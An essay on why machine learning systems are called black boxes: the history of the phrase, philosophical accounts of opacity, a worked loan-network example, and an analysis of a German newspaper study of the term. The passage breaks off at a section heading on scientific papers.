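# How non-experts and designers understand opaque machine learning systems

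## What people mean when they call machine learning a black box

Strictly, a black box is a system that an observer knows only by its inputs and outputs. Journalists, critics and many practitioners use the phrase more loosely for machine learning systems, which derive their rules from examples. They mean that someone does not or cannot understand how the system works, and often that nobody can, including the people who built it. Judging this broader claim requires knowing what these systems are, where the phrase came from, and how many different complaints it now covers.

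Davide Castelvecchi's 2016 Scientific American article *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* describes how Dean Pomerleau, a robotics graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, taught a computer to drive a Humvee through city streets in 1991. Pomerleau drove while the computer recorded the view from a camera and how he responded to it. After a few minutes, he let it steer alone. It drove well until the Humvee approached a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel to avoid a crash. He could not find the cause by inspecting the program. Only after testing its responses to many images did he discover that the network had been using the grass at the side of the road to steer, and that the bridge's appearance had disrupted its steering.

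### Rules that nobody wrote

Pomerleau had never told the computer to follow grass. His program was a neural network, a design loosely modelled on the brain, and it consisted of small computing units in layers. The first layer takes in raw data, such as the brightness of pixels. Each unit in the next layer combines the numbers that reach it and passes on a result, and the last layer yields the answer, in this case a direction to steer. Every connection carries a weight, a number that sets how much one unit's output counts for the next. In the usual form, a unit with three inputs computes

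output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b)

where the x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights, b is one more adjustable number and f is a simple fixed function. A patient person could do the sum on paper.

Training sets the network's weights, which typically start at random values. The program compares the network's answer on an example with the right answer, shifts each weight a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller, and repeats this with more examples until the answers are good enough. People write this procedure and choose the layers and the examples, but they don't choose the weights themselves.

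In an essay for Eurozine, the German writer and occasional programmer Kathrin Passig contrasts machine learning with a filter she wrote in 2008 to tell spammers from ordinary Twitter users. The filter checked whether more than 17 of an account's last 20 tweets contained a link, whether none of the 20 was a reply, and whether the profile included words like "free" or "bargain". It added a point for each yes, subtracted one for each no, and labeled an account a spammer if it scored three points. Passig chose the questions and how much each one counted. With machine learning, a programmer may still start from a list of features, but their weights are set by trial and error on known cases. Deep learning, which uses networks of many layers, usually doesn't need the list either. The network takes in pixels, and its middle layers come to respond to whatever helped during training. People use this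 method because nobody knows how to define a road in terms of pixel brightness.

It is also why Pomerleau could not simply look the answer up. He could have printed out every weight in his network, but a network spreads what it has learned over many connections, and no single connection has to represent grass. Pierre Baldi, a machine-learning researcher whom Castelvecchi interviewed, compared this to how the brain stores a phone number. The first digit is probably in a bunch of synapses, he said, with no well-defined sequence of bits that encodes it. Larger networks are even harder to interpret. In 2016 the roboticist Hod Lipson compared the dozen parameters in a formula-finding program of his with the millions in a neural network, and the largest language models now have hundreds of billions or more.

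Pomerleau had full access to the inside of his system but no way to interpret it. The term "black box" originally described a different problem, in which the inside was inaccessible.

### Where the phrase comes from

The most popular origin story traces the term "black box" to a real box. In autumn 1940, a British mission under Sir Henry Tizard brought the United States the cavity magnetron, the device that made high-performance radar possible. Philipp von Hilgers argued in 2010 that its container was the original black box. In his account, as summarised by Geitz, Vater and Zimmer-Merkle (2020) in *Black Boxes*, the physicist Edward Bowen carried the prototype over in a sealed black case with safeguards against unauthorised opening. The case itself is well attested. Brittain (1985), in *The Magnetron and the Beginnings of the Microwave Age*, calls it "a famous black tin trunk".

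The phrase may not have come from that trunk. Geitz and colleagues treat the story as one among several, and think it more plausible that "black box" began as "Black's box", after Harold S. Black, the Bell Laboratories engineer behind the feedback amplifier. Glanville (2017), in *Darkening the Black Box*, credits the concept to a thought experiment by the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell. The historian of science Peter Galison, in an interview with Cabinet (2003), placed the term in wartime radar work generally, where it meant that a circuit inside a box performed in a certain way and the user didn't need to know more. The evidence supports little more than an origin in electrical engineering around the time of the war.

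From there the phrase passed into cybernetics, the post-war study of control and communication in machines and animals. Ashby (1956) gave it a whole chapter in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. He describes an engineer who must work out what he can about the contents of a sealed box by applying any voltage he likes to its input terminals and observing what he can at its output terminals. Ashby says the problem sometimes arose literally, when a secret, sealed bomb-sight went wrong and somebody had to decide, without opening it, whether to send it back for repair or scrap it. The engineer keeps what Ashby calls a protocol, a record over time of each input state and the output state that went with it. In one imagined example, a box fallen from a flying saucer hums at 240 cycles per second when the experimenter does nothing and at 480 after he pushes a switch. Ashby concludes that everything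 one can learn about the box comes from re-coding this record.

This is the technical sense, and it contains no complaint. Pomerleau's hunt for the grass was black-box work of exactly Ashby's kind, carried out on a box that happened to be open. Often people adopt the stance by choice. A programmer who calls a function that computes square roots needs to know what it does and has no need to know how. Software testers speak of black-box testing when they check a program's behaviour without looking at its code, which Passig likens to test-driving a used car. Behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied how stimuli relate to responses and set aside what happens in between, treated people and animals in the same spirit. (Ashby's own psychologist, watching a rat in a maze, is more ambitious and hopes to deduce something about the neurons.)

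In the preface to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, Norbert Wiener, the founder of the field, called "black box" and "white box" convenient figures of speech "of not very well determined usage". He defined a black box as something that performs a definite operation on its input, though we do not necessarily know the structure by which it does so. He defined a white box as something we have built to a known plan to get a chosen result. A neural network fits neither definition comfortably, because its developers lay out the structure and choose the goal, but the operation that turns a given input into an output is learned from the data.

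The French sociologist of science Bruno Latour used the term "blackboxing" to describe how success hides technical work. Once a machine runs well or scientists agree on a fact, people attend to what goes in and what comes out and forget the complexity inside. On this account, black boxes have makers and histories, and people can take them apart again. Latour describes the parts inside a black box as often being black boxes themselves.

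### From method to complaint

People complained that nobody understands the machine long before deep learning, and Passig has traced the complaint back through five decades. In 1964 the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem wrote that cybernetics could in theory produce things whose structure no one would understand, and he called such a device a black box. Three years later the AI researcher Marvin Minsky mocked the idea that a program does only what its programmer told it to do, arguing that large programs had many programmers, none of whom understood the whole. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum gave a chapter of a 1976 book to "incomprehensible programs" that had outlasted the teams who wrote them. In 1987 Michael Haller, an editor at *Der Spiegel*, connected the old meaning of "black box" to the new one during a debate between Weizenbaum and a colleague. He said that complex operations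 are often impenetrable even to their programmers, so we fall back on the black box model and ask only what comes out when we put something in.

By the 1990s neural networks had become a standard example of a black box. Pomerleau told Castelvecchi that part of his thesis had been "to open up the black box", and in 1997 Benítez, Castro and Requena published *Are Artificial Neural Networks Black Boxes?* People also used the label for other systems. In 2008 the *New York Times* reported that Chris Volinsky, whose team was competing for the Netflix Prize for better film recommendations, admitted that its program had become a black box. Years later he told Passig that the report was fair, explaining that the final entry combined more than 800 models and there was no way to comprehend that fully.

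Passig takes this history as a warning against nostalgia for some earlier, transparent software, and she is right that there was no golden age. But her examples differ from Pomerleau's in that someone wrote each line of Weizenbaum's big programs for a reason, even if that person later left and the reason was forgotten. A weight in a trained network never had such a reason behind it. Understanding the old programs was largely a matter of recovering what people had once known, but with a network there may be nothing to recover, and someone has to work out an explanation for the first time.

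The legal scholar Frank Pasquale used the phrase in another sense in *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about credit scoring, search engines and finance. Much of his objection is to secrecy. Firms use trade-secret law to keep their formulas from the public, so a borrower may be unable to see a formula that the lender's own analysts understand. Disclosure could fix much of that problem, but it would not have helped Pomerleau, who already had all the information there was to disclose.

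Pasquale also alludes to the other familiar black box, the flight recorder, because the firms he describes constantly record people. The recorder is a misleading picture of an AI system. *Looking inside the black box* (2025), a study of the phrase in German journalism, points out that it need not even be black. Manufacturers seal it to keep it working undisturbed, and its purpose is to let investigators reconstruct what happened in an accident. Critics of machine learning are, if anything, asking for more recorders of this kind.

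### Opaque, inscrutable, magic, alien, grown

Several other words are used in much the same way, but each implies something slightly different. "Opaque" is the mildest. Castelvecchi writes that neural networks are as opaque as the brain, which neuroscientists can still study. Opacity is best taken as relative, since how hard a system is to understand depends on who is trying to understand it, which aspect they care about, and what access they have. "Inscrutable" sounds more final. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could destroy humanity, used it in *Time* in 2023 to describe the huge arrays of numbers inside language models.

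The word "magic" appears in *Magic boxes & machine learning*, a Towards Data Science essay that argues against the black box metaphor. The essay starts from the observation that the images people choose for technology reveal how they think about it. Calling a system magic shifts attention to the audience, since a trick baffles the people watching but not the person performing it. Calling a system "alien" is a claim about its concepts. Lipson asked Castelvecchi's readers to imagine meeting an intelligent species whose eyes had receptors for a fourth primary colour. Humans would struggle to understand how the species saw the world, and it would struggle to explain it to them.

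Another common description is that machine learning systems are "grown, not built". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, used a version of it in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* and credited it to his co-founder Chris Olah. The phrase fairly describes how training produces a system, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that people can't understand the result, since botanists have learned a lot about plants without having built them.

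### Which designers, and what sort of explanation

The word "designers" is ambiguous in the claim "Not even its designers understand it". In this literature, a designer may be a developer, who builds, trains or studies the model itself, or a product designer, who designs the interface, service or object in which someone uses the model. Product designers are often called UX (user experience) practitioners. The computer scientist Jeff Clune was speaking as a developer when he told Castelvecchi in 2016 that the people who make neural networks were no closer to understanding them than to understanding a human brain. Most of the research on the inside of language models came later.

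An example from the same article shows how opacity affects developers, designers and non-experts differently. Andrea Vedaldi, a computer scientist at Oxford, imagined a network trained on old mammograms, each labeled with whether the woman later developed breast cancer. The network might pick up signs of risk that no doctor knows about. Its developer could inspect every weight and still be unable to name those signs. A product designer would have to decide what to put on the clinic's screen, perhaps without seeing the weights. The doctor and the patient would both count as non-experts here, meaning people without training in machine learning who use a system or live with its results. The patient might have to decide about surgery based on a number from the network.

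One way to give her an explanation is to use an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow directly, like Passig's spam scorecard. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that the standard objection to such models, that simplicity reduces accuracy, is a myth, at least as a general rule. The trade-off often doesn't appear, Rudin says, when the data are structured and have meaningful features, as in a table of a borrower's income and debts. Camera pixels are not data of this kind. The researchers Castelvecchi spoke to conceded that transparent methods may do well on problems that someone has already put into abstract facts, but said they may do less well at extracting those facts from raw data.

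The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has given its output. Such an explanation can be convincing without being true of the model. Passig describes a system from 2016 that identified the bird in a photograph as a Kentucky warbler and gave the reason that it was yellow with a black cheek patch and a black crown. According to Passig, one program identified the bird, and a second then used the name to choose a description that people would find sensible. The description did not explain how the first program had reached its answer.

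Wiener had described a related but more careful procedure in 1961. An experimenter feeds the same random noise into an unknown circuit and a set of circuits whose structure is known, then multiplies each known circuit's output by the unknown circuit's output and averages the product over time. The average determines how much of that known circuit to include in a mixture. The finished mixture behaves like the unknown circuit, but Wiener added that its internal structure may be "vastly different".

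A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would have changed the output. In many countries, a bank that refuses a loan has a legal duty to say why, as the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani told Castelvecchi. A counterfactual answer might be that the bank would have lent the money if the applicant had earned 3,000 euros more a year. The applicant can check that, and perhaps act on it, while knowing almost nothing else about the model.

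## Turning "nobody understands it" into a claim that can be checked

On 9 November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany asked the audience at a university "AI Day" a multiple-choice question about which groups fully understand how modern AIs such as GPT or Claude really work. The options included computer scientists, mathematicians, employees of the big AI companies, and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The answer slide read "AIs are black boxes; no one fully understands how they actually work!" Henry (2026), an amateur researcher, describes the quiz in a blog post, *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*. He gave a short talk that day arguing that AI is not a black box, but he kept quiet during the quiz because he agreed that nobody fully understands these systems. He objects that the answer confuses being unable to look inside them with not having finished understanding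 what people see there.

The word "fully" also makes the answer hard to get wrong. Henry points out that biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s, and people still argue about what it does and why. We learn little about language models in particular from a claim that also holds for worms.

"Nobody understands it" can be checked once someone specifies who doesn't understand, what they don't understand, and what access they have. For example, a loan applicant who has only the bank's refusal letter may be unable to tell how much less debt would have got her the loan, even if the bank's analyst could work out the figure in a minute.

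### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a bank trains a tiny network to decide on loans. It takes in an applicant's income and debt, both in hundreds of thousands of euros, and passes them through two hidden units:

h1 = max(0, 2·income − debt)

h2 = max(0, debt − income)

score = h1 − 3·h2

The function max(0, …) turns any negative result into zero. The bank lends if the score is above 0.

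An applicant who earns 50,000 euros and owes 80,000 has an income of 0.5 and a debt of 0.8. Then h1 is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 and h2 is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The score is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, so the bank rejects her application.

Finding out what would have changed the decision takes little more work. For an income of 0.5 and any debt between 0.5 and 1, the score is 2.5 − 4·debt, which reaches zero at a debt of 0.625. The applicant would therefore have got the loan if she had owed less than 62,500 euros, which is a counterfactual explanation of the decision. With the debt she has, she would also have got it if her income had been above 64,000 euros.

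The same algebra gives the rule for everyone. If debt is no greater than income, h2 is zero and the bank lends to anyone with an income. If debt is at least twice income, h1 is zero and the bank refuses. In between, the score is 5·income − 4·debt. So the bank lends exactly when debt is less than 1.25 times income.

So anyone who has the six weights and knows some school algebra can work out the arithmetic, the counterfactual and the rule, but none of these explains why the weight on h2 is −3. If it were −4, the limit would fall to 1.2 times income, and somebody earning 50,000 and owing 61,000 would be refused the loan. The reason may be that many past customers whose debts exceeded their incomes failed to repay, or that a few unusual cases late in training had a large effect, but the weights don't show which. Even a complete list of the bank's decisions wouldn't determine the weights, since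 doubling both weights into h1 and halving the weight out of it leaves every score the same.

### Who is looking, and what they can see

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, a common starting point for sorting these cases, identifies three sources of opacity. Doboszewski and Elder (2026) list them in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* as scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy. If the bank keeps its six weights secret, the applicant can't work out her limit. If it prints them in the refusal letter, an applicant who can't read the formulas still can't. The bank's analyst knows the weights and can read the formulas, and six weights are few enough to follow. If the bank used a network too large to follow, neither the analyst nor the applicant would understand it.

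A real system can be opaque for one of these reasons and not another. Doboszewski and Elder repeat Rudin's example of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will reoffend. It is proprietary, so people outside the company can't see how it works, but its documentation indicates that it isn't too complex to understand. COMPAS is therefore a black box to a defendant but may well not be one to its developers.

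Pomerleau faced the reverse case, full access without understanding. AI3SD's *Interpreting opacity*, the abstract of a talk on neural networks, calls it puzzling that leading developers find their systems opaque even though they know everything that goes on inside. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) explains the same tension by arguing that a network is fully transparent mathematically, but that in general nobody can translate the formula into an intelligible account of what it models. In the loan network the translation is easy, because h2 is plainly the amount by which debt exceeds income. Few quantities inside a large network are so easy to interpret.

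Much of this literature builds on a definition by the philosopher Paul Humphreys. In 2009 he called a process opaque relative to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the parts that someone would need to know to explain or justify the result. He called it essentially opaque if the person cannot know them. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, explains that Humphreys meant practical impossibility, which depends on the person's limited time, money and computing power. Better tools can therefore make an essentially opaque system less opaque, so a claim that not even the developers can understand a system needs to specify the date it applies to.

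The word "all" causes the same trouble here as "fully" did in the quiz. Count enough elements as relevant, and every system is opaque to everyone. Zednik's remedy is to let the relevant elements depend on what each person needs to explain. His example is also a loan system, borrowed from Tomsett and colleagues (2018), who distinguish six roles:

- operators, such as the tellers who enter an applicant's details
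- executors, who use the output to decide on the loan
- decision-subjects, here the applicants
- data-subjects, the past customers whose records the bank used for training
- creators, who build and maintain the system
- examiners, who audit it

A teller needs to know what kind of value to enter in each box and which output to pass on. An engineer who wants to improve the system needs to know about the quantities between input and output. Zednik adapts a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr to sort such questions into what a program does, why it does it, how it does it, and where in the machine this happens. A list of every weight would answer few of these questions for an applicant, and it might not satisfy even an engineer, since deep networks can represent abstract properties that don't correspond neatly to single weights.

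The six roles do not include product designers, but whoever writes the refusal letter needs to know when the output is likely to mislead people.

Philosophers often consider a much narrower group of people than Zednik does. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), sets aside secrecy and lack of expertise to study only the opacity that troubles skilled creators and users. Doboszewski and Elder likewise focus on complexity that affects all users equally. This is reasonable for their purposes, but their conclusions then apply to experts with good access and can't establish whether an applicant understands, or could understand, her refusal.

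### Which part they do not understand

Even a developer can understand a system in one way but not another. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm the system carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency is knowing what happened when a particular machine ran the code on particular data.

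For the loan network, functional transparency means knowing the rule that debt must stay below 1.25 times income. Structural transparency means understanding how the program's lines produce that rule. An analyst would need run transparency to discover that a teller had typed 50,000 into an income box that expects 0.5. That mistake would lead the bank to lend to almost anyone, and studying the weights would not reveal it.

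Creel's examples show that it is easy to have one of the three without the others. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of telescopes carried by balloons, and reading the code won't reveal those errors. Cosmologists found coding errors in standard software by comparing the results of two packages, CLASS and CAMB, that were supposed to calculate the same thing. Risk scores for defendants may use arrest records that reflect racially skewed policing, so a person checking the scores has to know how the records were produced as well as what the program does with them.

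Creel reads Humphreys as expecting that people who could break a model into acceptable steps would understand the whole. She disagrees, because a programmer can always trace a program's steps but may still not know how they interact or how much each one contributes. She also rejects his emphasis on speed. A computer does even simple sums too fast for anyone to follow, but a person can check them afterwards from the code and the logs. Checking becomes infeasible when the program is too big.

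Creel distinguishes the algorithm that trains a neural network from the one that training produces. Developers know how the learning algorithm works but lack an account of how the learned algorithm reaches its classification, which is a gap in functional transparency.

In 2022, Florian Boge drew a related distinction between opacity about how a network learns and opacity about what it learns. Pomerleau's trouble with the grass and the imagined mammogram network's unnamed sign of cancer are both examples of the second kind. An analyst can know what the loan network learned without knowing how it arrived at −3.

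### Søgaard's test for where opacity comes from

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, asks what these distinctions leave unexplained, which is why a network is hard to understand even for someone with both skill and access. He starts by calling a network inference-opaque when experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives output y for input x. It is training-opaque when they can't say how, in general, its weights came from its training data. A doctor can defend a cancer diagnosis with either kind of explanation, by pointing to a patch on the scan that looks like a tumour or by saying that the patient's symptoms match those of past cancer patients.

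Søgaard then examines five properties that other writers have blamed for the opacity of neural networks. The networks are large. They are continuous, meaning that they pass along values on a sliding scale instead of a few fixed values. They are nonlinear because they use functions such as max(0, …). They are instrumental, his word for having hidden units that nobody assigned a meaning. They are also incremental, because training adjusts the weights one batch of examples at a time.

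Søgaard takes a model that people already find transparent, adds one property, and asks whether the model becomes opaque. He starts with a small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then questions, and a small Naive Bayes classifier, which combines a separate probability for each feature. Removing the property from a network would be a poor test of whether it matters, because the network could stay opaque for other reasons, just as shortening a book's sentences won't make it easy if its topic is also hard.

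He begins with size. A person can explain how a Naive Bayes model classified a short film review by saying that four positive words outweighed two negative ones. As reviews get longer, the list of words that mattered becomes too long for anyone to remember. Size alone can therefore make a model inference-opaque, but not training-opaque, because each number in even a huge Naive Bayes model is a simple statistic that someone can recompute from the data.

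Continuity fails the test, since small Naive Bayes models use continuous probabilities and people find them clear. Nonlinearity also fails, since small decision trees are nonlinear and just as clear. Søgaard compares a max(0, …) unit to a simple tax system in which the tax starts above a threshold, and the loan network, with two such units, needed only three cases. Instrumentality fails too. People have no trouble with mass as a quantity in physics, though it can also be written as volume times density, and a reader can see what h2 measures without having it defined in advance.

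Incrementality is different. Two past customers are enough to show why. Imagine an even simpler lender with

score = a·income + b·debt

where both weights start at 0 and the bank lends if the score is above 0. After each wrong refusal, training adds the customer's income to a and debt to b. After each wrong loan, it subtracts them. (This is a version of the perceptron, an early neural network that Søgaard also uses to make the point.) Anna earned 1, owed 1 and repaid her loan. Ben earned 0.5, owed 0.8 and didn't repay.

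If training goes through Anna and then Ben three times, the weights end up at 0.5 and −0.4, and the bank refuses Ben. If Ben comes first, the weights end up at 1 and 0.4 after three rounds, and the bank lends to anyone with an income. The customers and the procedure are the same, but someone who sees only the final weights can't tell which order produced them. Søgaard concludes that incrementality is enough for training-opacity even in a network with two weights. It can't cause inference-opacity, because the same weights could in principle have come from the random starting draw, and they would be just as easy or hard to read.

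He makes an exception for methods that guarantee the same result in any order, such as the decision-tree algorithm ID5R. The little lender happens to illustrate the exception too, because a fourth round with Ben first also brings its weights to 0.5 and −0.4. With those weights, it lends exactly when debt is below 1.25 times income. The loan network, a different model with a different history, follows the same rule.

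| Property | In the loan network? | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | No, six weights | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Yes | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Yes | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Yes | No | No |
| Incrementality | Yes, with the usual training | No | Yes, unless order cannot affect the result |

From this Søgaard draws what he calls a bold hypothesis, that no small model is inference-opaque, though he admits he has no proof that size is the only cause. The hypothesis is harder to refute than it looks, because if someone objects that one max(0, …) is easy to understand but a long chain of them is not, Søgaard counts the chain's length as size. Yet size covers different kinds of difficulty. In a large Naive Bayes model, a person can look at each word's weight on its own, while a weight in a network matters only in combination with many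 others. Søgaard acknowledges these interdependencies and concedes in a footnote that some parameters play more complex roles than others.

His definition also depends on what experts can say "upon inspection". Pomerleau learned about the grass by experiment, so a network can count as inference-opaque on this definition even if people can learn a good deal about it by testing it.

### Where the philosophers disagree

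Some of the remaining disputes are about which systems count as opaque. John Zerilli distinguishes models that a person can take in all at once from models that a person can only inspect piece by piece, and he makes linearity a condition of both. Søgaard's counterexample is a model that reports "confident" when a probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, which is nonlinear but obvious. The loan network is another. Boge holds that opacity about what was learned is unique to deep networks. Søgaard replies that researchers commonly find the same kind in other learning methods, though he allows that he and Boge may not mean quite the same thing. The term still seemed unsettled in 2025, judging by the title of Raleigh and Knoks's paper in *Minds and Machines* that year, *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks*.

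*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) and Søgaard mostly address different questions about training, although their disagreement here seems sharper. The paper describes the training procedure as transparent and only the trained network as opaque. Students in a first machine learning course often have to program that procedure themselves. Søgaard asks how particular weights came from particular data. The bank's analyst could know the procedure by heart and still have no idea where the −3 came from.

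*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) conflicts with Søgaard. It argues that "learning opacity" remains even with full access to the learning mechanism, and it looks to complexity science for the cause. Søgaard thinks we can find out what led a network to its weights, but only with the training history. He regards this as an advantage over human doctors, whose formative experiences nobody recorded.

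The main question is whether a complete training log counts as an answer. For a billion weights and a million batches of examples, the log could contain a quadrillion changes. An investigator could look up any one of them, and that may be enough to settle whether a certain record was ever used in training. But the log wouldn't be a reason that anyone could state in a paragraph. Søgaard compares the task to asking how someone came to be the person they are, so he seems to accept that access is only part of it.

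### From six weights to billions

A large network keeps some of what made the loan network understandable. Every computation is explicit, as Søgaard says, and someone could in theory print it all out. But a person doing one multiplication a second, day and night, would need about 32 years to work a single input through a network that uses each of a billion weights once. Creel cites the computer scientist Zachary Lipton's test of whether a human can step through every calculation in reasonable time, which the loan network passes easily and a network this large fails.

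Counterfactuals remain much more practical for large networks, because finding one takes only queries. A person who didn't know the bank's weights could hold income at 0.5 and try debts of 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.65 and 0.625. The bank would lend at 0.4 and 0.6 and refuse at the others, so its limit at that income is between 0.6 and 0.625. The size of the network hardly affects this search, but a large network's decision may flip more than once as debt rises, so there may be no single limit. A chatbot takes free text, so there are endless small changes to try. A counterfactual also covers only one applicant and leaves the rule for everyone else unknown.

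That rule is the main thing lost. There may be no short and accurate statement of it. Søgaard compares the task to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*, where a half-page summary has to leave out more than a full-page one. Some methods let developers remove 19 of every 20 weights with only a small loss in performance, but a network of a million weights would still have 50,000. Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that seem to have mattered most, are short enough to read, but the studies Søgaard cites found existing ones unreliable. Researchers would need experiments to find out how much of the rule they can recover by tracing computations inside a model.

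Scale makes it harder to investigate why a network's weights have the values they do, but that explanation was already missing when there were only six weights. Researchers try to trace a network's outputs to particular training examples, but if two networks train on the same data in the same order from different random starting weights, different examples will influence each one.

### Filling in the blanks

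The quiz answer means different things depending on whom it describes. Someone who uses GPT or Claude over the internet can't look inside the model. Henry is right that this is a limit of access, because anyone who holds a model's weights can read its internal state layer by layer. When the claim is about employees of the companies that hold the weights, it has to mean something else, perhaps that they can't state the general rule or that they can't say why training produced it. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the other.

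The grid below describes the loan network and assumes the bank gives each person certain access. To use it for another system, you would replace the people and write down their access before judging any other cell. Each cell should stand for a question with a right answer, such as at what debt this applicant would have got the loan, because people can feel they understand a system and still get such questions wrong. The answers also depend on skill, so an examiner who can't read the formulas would have "no" all the way across. For a network with billions of weights, the first column to revisit is the general rule, because every plain "yes" in it depended on the loan network having only six weights.

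| Person | Access | How did this score come about? | What would change the decision? | What is the general rule? | Why did training give these weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Her own figures and the decision | No | Only if the bank tells her | No | No |
| Teller | Can enter figures and see decisions | No | Yes, by trying other figures | Roughly, after many tries | No |
| Product designer | A test copy that returns decisions | No | Yes, by trying other figures | Roughly, after many tries | No |
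| Examiner | Weights and code | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developer without a training log | Weights, code and training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Developer with a training log | All of that, plus every update in order | Yes | Yes | Yes | Step by step, at this size |

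## Measuring how people use the label

Shoshany's answer slide is one example of someone calling AI a black box that no one understands. Researchers can measure how common this description is by collecting texts that use the phrase, or by asking people to describe AI and seeing whether the phrase comes up. Recent studies have tried both methods, but neither team set out to count the claim that nobody understands AI, so getting even a rough figure from their results takes some care.

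### Counting the phrase in newspapers

In *Looking inside the black box*, the study of German-language journalism, four researchers in Karlsruhe and Tübingen searched LexisNexis, a commercial archive of press articles, for articles from 2020 to 2022. Their search terms were "blackbox", "black box" and "black-box", each with an asterisk to include longer forms of the word. The search returned 5,264 articles.

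There were too many articles to read closely, so the researchers drew eight at random from each of the 36 months. These 288 articles came from 126 outlets, mostly in Germany, Switzerland and Austria. The outlets included trade papers as well as national and local newspapers.

A fixed monthly quota keeps the reading manageable, but it makes an article from a busy month less likely to be selected than one from a quiet month. If one month has 100 hits, 10 of them about AI, and another has 300 hits, 150 of them about AI, equal samples from the two would put the AI share at around 30%. The true share is 40% (160 of 400). Weighting each month by its number of hits would correct the estimate. The quota also hides any growth in the total number of hits. The researchers ended their study period with the release of ChatGPT because they expected it to bring more talk of black boxes, but only eight of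 their articles date from the month after its release on 30 November 2022.

They then coded every occurrence of the phrase by hand, recording its topic, the ideas that the surrounding text attached to it (such as a lack of knowledge, or surveillance) and whether its tone was negative, neutral or positive. Most occurrences got a single topic, but when several mattered equally, the researchers recorded them all. For example, when an Austrian politician called the country's Covid relief agency a black box into which billions of taxpayers' money disappeared, they recorded the topics as politics, finance and Covid.

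| Topic | Codes | Share of all topic codes |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and business | 90 | 25% |
| Transport | 58 | 16% |
| Politics | 45 | 13% |
| Artificial intelligence | 43 | 12% |
| Covid-19 | 30 | 8% |
| People and groups | 28 | 8% |
| Science and technology | 26 | 7% |
| Law | 17 | 5% |
| Bodily and mental processes | 17 | 5% |

AI accounts for 43 of 354 topic codes, or about 12%. Those codes come from at most 43 of the 288 articles, or 15%. The raw number of hits would greatly overstate how often journalists call AI a black box, because about seven in eight topic codes are for other subjects.

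Journalists in the sample used "black box" for more than flight recorders and similar devices in cars and ships. They also applied it to puberty, a household's food waste, batteries, Vladimir Putin and the changing rooms of football clubs during the pandemic. One called train delays a total black box, using the phrase as a metaphor even in a story about transport. Finance probably comes first partly because LexisNexis holds many business publications, as the researchers acknowledge.

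When the subject was AI, the tone was mostly negative. The researchers found 33 negative, 16 neutral and 5 positive codes among the 43 cases. These add up to 54 because 11 cases got two codes, one of which was always negative. So 33 of the 43 cases (77%) were at least partly negative, and 22 (51%) were only negative. Both figures are correct, but giving only the first makes the press look more hostile to AI.

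Comparing AI with other topics is harder because the figures don't seem to count the same thing. For finance, the study reports 208 tone codes (156 negative, 42 neutral and 10 positive) for 90 topic codes. The ratio for AI is far lower.

### Four uses that nobody counted

The researchers derived four ways of using the phrase from their codes. It can be a technical term, as with a data recorder, or it can mean something that people do not understand, something that a person or institution hides on purpose, or something hidden with malicious intent. A Stuttgart newspaper used it in the last sense when it wrote that clerical rulers had turned their country into a black box by cutting off the internet for six days.

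The study counts topics, associations and tone, but not how often each of the four uses occurs. Those counts would have been useful because the line between the technical sense of "black box" and the complaint runs between the first use and the other three. Two of the researchers' examples put AI on opposite sides of that line, though another reader could easily have classified them the other way round. Their example of AI under the technical sense is a statement in an electronics magazine that the way modern AI reaches its decisions remains hidden. Their examples of the second use include a statement in a business newsletter that nobody can comprehend how an AI's result came about.

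The usual check is to have two people code the same passages separately and compare the results. The four researchers relied on discussion and consensus instead, and they say so. A bare percentage of agreement wouldn't have settled much in any case. If two coders each mark 12% of passages as complaints by pure guesswork, they will still agree on 79% of them, since 0.12² + 0.88² is about 0.79. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

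kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two coders who agreed on 90% of the passages would score (0.90 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79), or about 0.5, halfway between the agreement expected by chance and perfect agreement.

The researchers also didn't record whose knowledge was lacking when they coded "lack of knowledge", the most common association across all topics, with 159 codes. Some of the articles do specify this. The Swiss tabloid *Blick* compared the country's highest court to social media algorithms whose logic even their programmers can no longer fully grasp. A Euractiv report on EU liability rules mentioned AI systems that may exceed their own developers' understanding. A new study could record who supposedly fails to understand and what they fail to understand, and then count how often articles claim that even the designers don't understand.

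It would also need more search terms, because a search for "black box" misses articles that make the same complaint without using the phrase, such as one saying that nobody knows how ChatGPT works. Somebody would also have to check the hits against the originals. *Looking inside the black box* quotes nearly the same sentence about the explainability of AI twice, crediting it once to the IT site cio.de and once to a newspaper report whose headline, in English, is "Body parts and black box found in the sea". The second credit is presumably a mix-up.

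### Counting it in scientific papers

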